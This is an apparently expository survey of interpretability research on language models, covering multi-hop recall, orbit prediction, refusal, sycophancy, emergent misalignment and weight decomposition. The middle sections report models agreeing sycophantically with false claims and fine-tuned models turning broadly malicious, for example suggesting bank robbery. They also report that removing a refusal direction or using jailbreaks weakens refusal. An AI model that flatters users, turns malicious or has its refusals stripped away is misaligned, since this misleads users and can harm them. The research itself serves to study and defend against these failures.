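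Unlike a person, who can use the same memory twice, a model passes an activation through each layer only once. If it identifies John Lennon only in a late layer, the activation may already have passed the layers that could have retrieved his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, counting a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. The figures therefore show how often a correction was possible, not how often a fixed procedure would succeed.

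*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers another, speculative reason for such failures. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce Hay as an answer. To use the separate fact that Hay was born in Showing, it must start a new lookup from Hay, and the representation that suits the first role may not work in the second. If so, researchers who look for a single representation of Hay have missed that the model represents Hay differently in each role.

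Shortcuts and real two-step recall can also occur together. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that it reaches this answer partly through features for Texas and partly through a shortcut that bypasses them. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The expected split into two steps therefore describes only one of the model's routes to the answer.

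### Predicting orbits without Newton's force law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned this law.

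They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. To examine how it generalises from small amounts of new data, they made 100 small datasets in which the target was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained the transformer further on each. A model that organises orbits by these quantities should give similar outputs for similar physical states. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

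Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict the force itself. They summarised its predictions for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, using a program that searches for a formula.

| Sample | Formula recovered for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
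| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. It had an advantage over the transformer, which could learn little about a light planet's mass from positions. Such a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. But this advantage does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. The formulas are best read as a sign that the transformer had no consistent force law, not as five laws it had learned.

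The researchers ran a similar test on models trained to predict legal Othello moves. These models also generalised poorly from the state of the board, and tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. Earlier probes had recovered nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, so a network does not necessarily generalise from the state of the board even when researchers can read that state from it.

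In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit result to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins began with unrelated vectors, and even after training, a linear readout of position from these vectors reached an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could not calculate accurate distances or forces.

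Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. Two are enough for Newton's method over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

All the simulations used the same sun, so the acceleration depends only on the current position. When the context held two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the properties of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. When it held 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions.

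A network that lacks Newton's categories, such as force, may therefore have Kepler's, such as the shape of the orbit. This evidence comes only from probes on simplified orbits, so it shows what information can be decoded from the networks but not whether they use it.

### When the expected steps appear

The orbit experiments suggest that an expected step appears when the network has no easier way to get the answer. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to do this reliably, so it has to compute something like the force. Liu and colleagues varied the number of positions deliberately, so their result is more informative than a comparison between unrelated tasks.

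The same explanation fits addition and recall, although the studies of those tasks did not test it directly. Carrying helps people because they add one column of digits at a time. GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models received each number in these experiments as a single token, so they had no separate columns to work through. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might add differently. In recall, a model needs the intermediate answer to connect the two facts if it has learned them only separately, but not if it has often seen the song and the mother mentioned together.

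Training also affects whether the steps appear. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can answer questions with up to four hops if they are trained on a large amount of data. Probes detected all the intermediate answers at the last position, with earlier hops in shallower layers, and the models relied on these answers to produce the final one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same order in a model trained on two-hop questions. The intermediate answer was strongly present by layer 5, and the second hop began after that.

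## 2024–2026: refusal, sycophancy and misalignment as researchers and models divide them

Companies that build chat models train them to decline harmful requests, to be honest with users instead of flattering them, and to behave well in situations the training did not cover. Refusal, sycophancy and misalignment are labels for what people see in a model's replies. Several internal processes may produce replies with the same label, which would be a missed split. A shared process may also produce replies that people regard as unrelated, in which case the boundary between them is an assumed split.

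### Refusing a request and recognising harm

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction controls whether a chat model refuses. Removing this direction made models refuse far less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Many researchers thought the direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

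Researchers usually compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Harmfulness and refusal always change together in this comparison, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the two exceptions, harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They recorded activations from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The model has read the full instruction by both positions, but refusal seemed to form mainly at the closing markers.

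At each position, the researchers located the clusters for the two ordinary groups, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to.

| Exception | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

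The activations therefore group requests by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's response at the second. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another way to read the second column. The model might still be sorting requests by harmfulness at the end of the prompt and have misclassified the exceptions, for example accepting a harmful request because it had classified it as harmless.

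Ordinary steering does not settle this. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. Two accounts predicted the same result, as with the edits to Othello-GPT.

The team's reply-inversion test makes the predictions differ. It follows each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word of agreement now means the request is harmful. The table gives the typical answers Zhao and colleagues report.

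| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering along harmfulness changes the model's answer about harm in both rows. Steering along refusal mostly doesn't change the answer for harmless requests, which the team interprets as the model's judgment staying the same. That row is weak evidence on its own, because a direction that only favours the word "No" would give the same result. The second row is more informative, because the answer would have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction represented harmfulness. It changed to "No", so the direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question is.

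A reader of the team's online summary objected that "No" answers the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer it. The reader suggested that if adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the direction may not govern refusal at all. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to produce words that mean refusal, and that the context determines which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than what the reader meant by refusal, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

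The evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence about what the refusal direction represents. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, weaken the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) starts from this separation and describes a form of training that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions move together.

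Refusal and harmfulness each divide further. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, from 2025, identified several refusal directions that work independently. Maruyama and Pace followed the directions for seven kinds of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B, a model with public snapshots. The directions for violence, financial crime and drug offences stayed fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations stayed apart from them. Adding harmfulness directions from late in training raised the model's refusal rate from about 31% to nearly 100% in some cases, but subtracting them lowered it only modestly. Harmfulness therefore looks like one of several inputs to refusal.

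Maruyama and Pace also give a reason to be cautious about clusters. Their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even in the untrained network, which can't have learned anything about harm. When they had the prompts reworded, the early scores fell in several categories, so much of the separation had come from vocabulary. Vocabulary could also explain some of the clustering in the earlier study. The reply-inversion test is less exposed to this problem because it depends on a change in the model's answer.

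Producing harmful text may be a third process. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a very small set of weights that supported harmful replies. The models then produced far less harmful text but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm also reduced the others. Recognition thus seems to differ somewhat between kinds of harm, while production relies on many of the same weights.

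### Three behaviours called sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with its user too readily or flatters them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether these two habits share a mechanism, and whether agreeing with a false claim differs internally from agreeing with a true one. They used questions about arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only those the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that ignorance could not explain a wrong answer.

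| | Reply is correct | Reply is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Reply disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats the claim, the reply is sycophantic agreement. If the model also calls the user brilliant, the reply contains sycophantic praise. The researchers varied praise independently of correctness. They then found a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour by comparing examples of that behaviour with all the other examples.

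In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about 0.07. From layer 30 onward they became somewhat more similar again. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

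Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
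| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is strong evidence against a single unit for sycophancy. But it doesn't show that sycophantic agreement is a unit of its own, because two more general properties could produce the same results. Suppose the model represents whether a reply agrees with the user along one direction, with value a or −a, and whether the reply is correct along a perpendicular direction, with value c or −c. Genuine agreement is then at (a, c) and sycophantic agreement at (a, −c), while correct disagreement is at (−a, c) and incorrect disagreement at (−a, −c).

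If all four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives a sycophantic direction along (a, −c) and a genuine one along (a, c). The similarity between these directions is:

cosine = (a² − c²) / (a² + c²)

The cosine between the two directions is 0.99 when correctness is weak (c = 0.07a) and 0.07 when it is nearly as strong as agreement (c = 0.93a). The directions would therefore separate as the model works out whether the reply is correct, even if no part of the model represented sycophancy.

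The same two properties could also explain the selective steering. Moving along (a, −c) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. If the user's claim is false, both pushes make the model more likely to repeat it. If the claim is true, they oppose each other, so genuine agreement changes little. Sycophantic agreement would then be like the width of the rectangle in the earlier example, a quantity that researchers can read and steer even though the network stores something else. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. Praise is harder to explain this way, since it stayed nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement.

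The separation was weaker in more natural conversations. In one test, users pressed a false belief over several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B along sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. The effects on how many times the model reversed its position were much closer, with an increase of 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

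### A sycophancy direction that also reduced agreement with facts

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports a less encouraging result about steering. Buchan presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic. If the model agrees that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, that dogs are better than cats, it is following the user. If it agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat, it is probably relying on the fact.

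Buchan found a direction by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, then added it at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement with true statements also fell, by 14% from a starting rate of 96%, so the model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing was real. A test that used only the false side of each factual topic would not have shown this drop, because the model already almost never agreed with the false statements.

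The two studies' findings are more alike on representation than on steering. Buchan compared the main directions of variation for sycophantic and factual agreement and found little overlap, with a similarity of about 0.15, where 1 means identical. Random divisions of the same activations averaged 0.32. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both kinds of agreement.

The researchers probably disagree about steering mostly because they constructed their directions differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, while Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement. On factual topics, the model usually accepted true statements and rejected false ones, so both of Buchan's groups contained many correct replies. Correctness therefore largely cancels out, leaving a direction for agreement alone.

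The choice of layer may also have contributed. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement share a direction in early layers, and that selective steering in Qwen3-30B began to work around layer 20. Layer 8 of Llama's 32 may come before the two directions separate. But steering at a later layer did not solve the problem for this direction. Buchan found the same unwanted effect at layer 16 and almost no effect at layer 24.

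A difference between models is a less likely explanation, because Vennemeyer and colleagues achieved selective steering in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to Buchan's model. Buchan also tried Mistral-7B, but steering reduced its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small an effect for a useful comparison.

The size of the unwanted effect depended on the prompt. Buchan's main prompt cast the model as a friend having a casual conversation. Before any steering, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% with a prompt that cast it as an expert. At half the original steering strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt but by only 3% under the friendly one. The friendly prompt therefore did not cause the problem and may have hidden part of it.

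The studies also used "sycophancy" for different behaviour. Buchan's sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, while Vennemeyer and colleagues studied claims the model could identify as false. By Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition, Buchan's model showed very little sycophantic agreement. Building both kinds of direction in one model, from one set of prompts, would show how much it matters how the directions are built.

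A direction that represents agreement alone would not explain everything in Buchan's results. Steering along it should affect both kinds of agreement about equally, but sycophantic agreement fell much more. Buchan suggests that the effect of steering may develop differently as the model writes its reply, or that individual attention heads carry a distinction that is hard to isolate in the residual stream.

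### Insecure code and general malice

Models seem to connect forms of misalignment that people treat as separate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

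The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

People would describe the training as teaching a model to write insecure code, and the result as a generally malicious model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took the gap between these descriptions as a sign that neither captures what fine-tuning changes inside the model. They first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

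The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on GPT-4o's activations and looked for entries that became more active after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 candidates, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest becomes active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play such a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona".

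Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. To explain this, the researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, a villain is likely to give bad advice, so training can easily make bad advice more probable by strengthening a villainous character, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

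Later researchers found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62% in Gemma 3 27B, higher than in any of the fine-tuned models.

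Human categories still played a part in this search. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment, and the researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions and looking for themes such as manipulation. Only about a fifth of these candidates induced misalignment. To check the selection, the researchers also steered with random features from the same pool of strongly changed ones. In three models, the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen ones, so the descriptions were a useful guide.

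### Evidence that the structure comes before the training

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model can already imitate, researchers should be able to find that character beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was given identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations came from the description.

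Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in each of four subject areas, including code and sports. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned.

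Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may be why misalignment did not spread. Orgad and colleagues provide better evidence. They removed a small set of weights before fine-tuning, which reduced misalignment in other areas while still letting the models learn the narrow behaviour. In most cases, removing weights identified from one subject also worked for another.

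Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, each fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They ranked attention heads by how much each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of five heads reduced misaligned replies from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. The medical model's rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% when the researchers replaced random heads. These figures come from only nine prompts. All three copies also started from the same weights, so different models may not share these heads.

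### How general the effect is

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently after training on insecure code. Both had more than 200 billion weights. Vetter and colleagues found it in all four of the much smaller models they tested, but they trained those models on bad advice and asked different questions. Bad advice may be closer to general malice than insecure code is. Nadaf warns against comparing rates from different sets of questions.

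Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the broad misbehaviour came late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misbehaviour while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Writing insecure code and being generally malicious are therefore partly separate in the model, since it can learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious.

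The original control does not always work either. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, insecure code led to misaligned replies in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and the same code with an educational purpose did so in 4.5% to 8.0%. This counts against the simple explanation that the model infers malice from the apparent intention behind the code, at least for a model of this size.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but differences in reply length explained much of the effect. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery, in which about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misaligned replies. Reply length may have contributed to that result too, but it would not easily explain why steering along particular features causes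 misalignment when steering along random ones does not.

Even with a shared persona, a model can treat different kinds of bad behaviour differently. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. In Gemma 2, three features that Vetter and colleagues tested each produced a different kind of reply to the same prompt: demands for worship, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation.

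The type of task may affect how misalignment spreads more than the subject does. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads fairly evenly between subjects, but less evenly between tasks such as tutoring and giving criticism. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject was more likely to tutor badly in others than a model trained to give bad criticism. Dividing misalignment by task therefore has some basis in how the model generalises, whereas dividing it by subject is closer to an assumption by researchers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one. It reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

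## 2025–2026: splitting the weights instead of the activations

The directions and dictionary entries that researchers linked to refusal, sycophancy and misalignment describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. The network computes these activations using its weights and simple operations such as ReLU. Starting in 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and later at the company Goodfire looked for a network's units by splitting its weights instead.

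Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argued that a network's weights are a natural place to look for its mechanisms, the separate pieces of computation behind its behaviour, because training writes everything the network learns into them. Neurons, attention heads and layers often don't match these mechanisms, so a neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Dictionaries of activations have other problems, including feature splitting. A transcoder replaces an MLP block with a wider network of a different design, which makes it hard to work out which of the original weights to change.

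Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Braun and colleagues expect a single pattern of weights to hold this fact, even if the pattern covers many neurons in several layers. Removing the pattern should change the output when the network uses the fact, and make no difference otherwise.

### From toy networks to a language model

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes a network as a sum of parts, each as large as the network. Training pushes the parts to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be needed as rarely as possible. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output.

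Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one, 50 neurons computed approximations of 100 separate functions, so no division into neurons could match the functions. APD found a part for each function, even when the neurons were spread over two layers, although more parts then mixed two functions. In another network, which stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small.

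In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) listed three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Each part took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers had to choose k in advance, and the method worked only with a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed. Their replacement, SPD, uses much smaller parts and trains a function to predict which ones the network needs for a given input. It tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the other parts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones, without shrinking the parts' weights.

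SPD's function for estimating each part's importance used the activation at a single position, which is a problem for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for "manager" than the first, but the function could give both the same importance. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) let the function compare positions. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one part that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely, with little effect on the basketball sentence. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. It seems to store the link from Woods to golf separately from the link from golf to Woods, though a person would probably count them as one fact.

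*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole language model with a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

| Method | Size of each part | How it decides which parts an input needs | How it tests the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | The whole network | Gradient estimates and a fixed k | Runs the top k parts alone |
| SPD | A simple piece of one weight matrix | A trained function | Removes the other parts by random amounts |
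| VPD | A simple piece of one weight matrix | A trained function that sees every layer and position | Also searches for the most damaging removals |

### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

A weight matrix W turns an activation x into a new list of numbers, Wx. VPD writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. Each has a reading direction v and a writing direction u. It measures how strongly x points along v, then writes that amount of u:

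Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + (v₃·x)u₃ + … + Δx

The remainder Δ contains whatever the parts leave out. The method can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

A second network, the causal-importance function, reads the model's activations and gives every part a number g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the part there, and 0 means that removing it should not matter. During training, VPD multiplies each part by

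m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the part stays. If g is 0, m equals r, so the part may be present, absent or anything in between.

VPD trains the parts and the function together to meet four conditions:

1. **The parts add up to the original weights.** The remainder makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small.
2. **Each input needs few parts.** A penalty grows with the values of g.
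3. **The unneeded parts can be removed in any combination.** The output must stay close to the original for every permitted choice of r. The remainder always counts as unneeded.
4. **Each part is simple.** Every part is rank-one, and a further penalty discourages parts that are needed very often.

The fourth condition includes the extra penalty because a single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. If a part is needed s times in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). This quantity is about 25.4 for one part needed 8 times, but about 18.6 in total for two parts needed 4 times each. The second condition alone gives no reason to separate the jobs, since the parts are needed 8 times in total either way.

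### Why any combination of removals has to work

A penalty that favours rarely used parts could also lead the method to split one mechanism into many narrow ones. The third condition prevents this, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a matrix copies two numbers to its output unchanged, and the training data contain only the inputs (3, 4) and (4, 3). The natural decomposition has one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second, and copying either input requires both parts.

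A false decomposition can appear to do better by using one part for each input. Part A reads and writes along (3, 4), scaled to reproduce that input exactly. Part B does the same for (4, 3). A remainder makes the parts add up to the original weights. Only A then seems necessary for (3, 4), and only B for (4, 3).

But B also responds to (3, 4), because the two inputs point in similar directions. It adds (3.84, 2.88), and the remainder cancels this by adding (−3.84, −2.88).

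| Parts switched on for the input (3, 4) | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and the remainder | (3, 4) |
| A alone | (3, 4) |
| A and B | (6.84, 6.88) |
| A and the remainder | (−0.84, 1.12) |

The false decomposition passes if B and the remainder are removed together, but fails if either is removed alone. Marking B as needed doesn't help, because the remainder must still be removable. The natural decomposition doesn't have this problem, so the method chooses it even though it needs two parts per input. Without this condition, a method could, in an extreme case, invent a part for every passage in the training data and reproduce every output without revealing anything about how the network works.

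Testing every combination is impossible, so VPD samples some at random and searches for others that do the most damage. The search repeatedly adjusts the values of r to push the output further from the original. Random removals alone can miss rare but serious failures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the search, they could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random.

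The difference matters for explaining individual predictions. Given "The princess lost", their model assigned "her" a probability of 0.586. They first looked for a small set of parts that could produce this prediction, without testing other combinations. Six parts were enough, and using only those raised the probability to 0.895. One group of parts carried information about "princess" to the next position, while another responded to the verb and favoured a pronoun. But when they used a search to choose which of the other parts to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts did not account for how the model suppresses other words.

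With the search included, the set grew to 150 parts, and the probability under damaging removals was 0.443. Researchers who look for the smallest working set of components may therefore find a much simpler route to the answer than the one the model uses.

### Results on a four-layer model

The model had 67 million weights and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 28 million weights outside the token vectors. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token position.

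They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available. At every capacity, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, the number of active entries grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. In a transcoder of about 4,000 entries, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder of about 32,000. The corresponding figure for VPD was 2.7%.

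This is strong evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting in this model, but it does not show that the method finds the same parts every time. Between runs that differed only in random seed, VPD's best-matching directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders.

The parts also replaced the model's MLP blocks more accurately than transcoders did with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting those units. But the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

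When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The best transcoders raised the model's prediction loss by less than VPD did, provided that the test matched their training. For example, transcoders trained with the original activations as input raised the loss by about 0.23 with 16 active entries per layer, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when their inputs were instead the imperfect outputs of earlier transcoders, transcoders trained this way raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD was more consistent, raising the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tests.

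To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several passages that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder entries and better than entries trained on the final output. These scores ignore causal importances below 0.1, and including them made the scores much lower.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the needed parts switched on, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The third condition also holds only roughly. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence between the predictions and the original model's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, it was 25.3.

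Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible removal. Many unused parts each add a little noise, which normally cancels out, but a search could choose removals that leave only the noise pushing in one direction. They have no precise rule for how much robustness is enough.

### Attention heads as a mistaken unit

Most earlier studies of attention took the head as the unit of analysis. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The closer the match, the more information the head copies from that key's position. If a head attended mainly to the token just before the current one, researchers called it a "previous token head".

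The four-layer model has one too. In its second layer, head 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token, and an analyst looking for a single responsible head could easily overlook them.

One matrix computes the queries for all six heads in a layer, and another computes the keys. A rank-one part of the query matrix can therefore write to several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key parts in this layer had weights in every head. This alone is weak evidence that the model's computations span heads, because nothing in the method encourages a part to stay within one head.

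They then examined the two largest parts, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. The model needed the query part on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. Both had their largest weights in head 1 but also had substantial weights in other heads. The researchers calculated how much this pair adds to the attention score at each distance between two tokens. In several heads, the contribution was large for recent tokens and small or negative for distant ones.

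Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect. Attending to the previous token is therefore better described as one operation shared by several heads than as the role of head 1. The heads seem to copy different information from that token, perhaps because one head can't carry it all, but the evidence for this is weaker.

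Head 1 also contributes to another behaviour. The same query part interacts with a second key part, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, such as a comma or the start of a new line. Most heads in the layer contribute, some attending only a few tokens back and one much further. The layer's behaviours therefore don't divide up by head, since one head contributes to several behaviours and each behaviour involves several heads.

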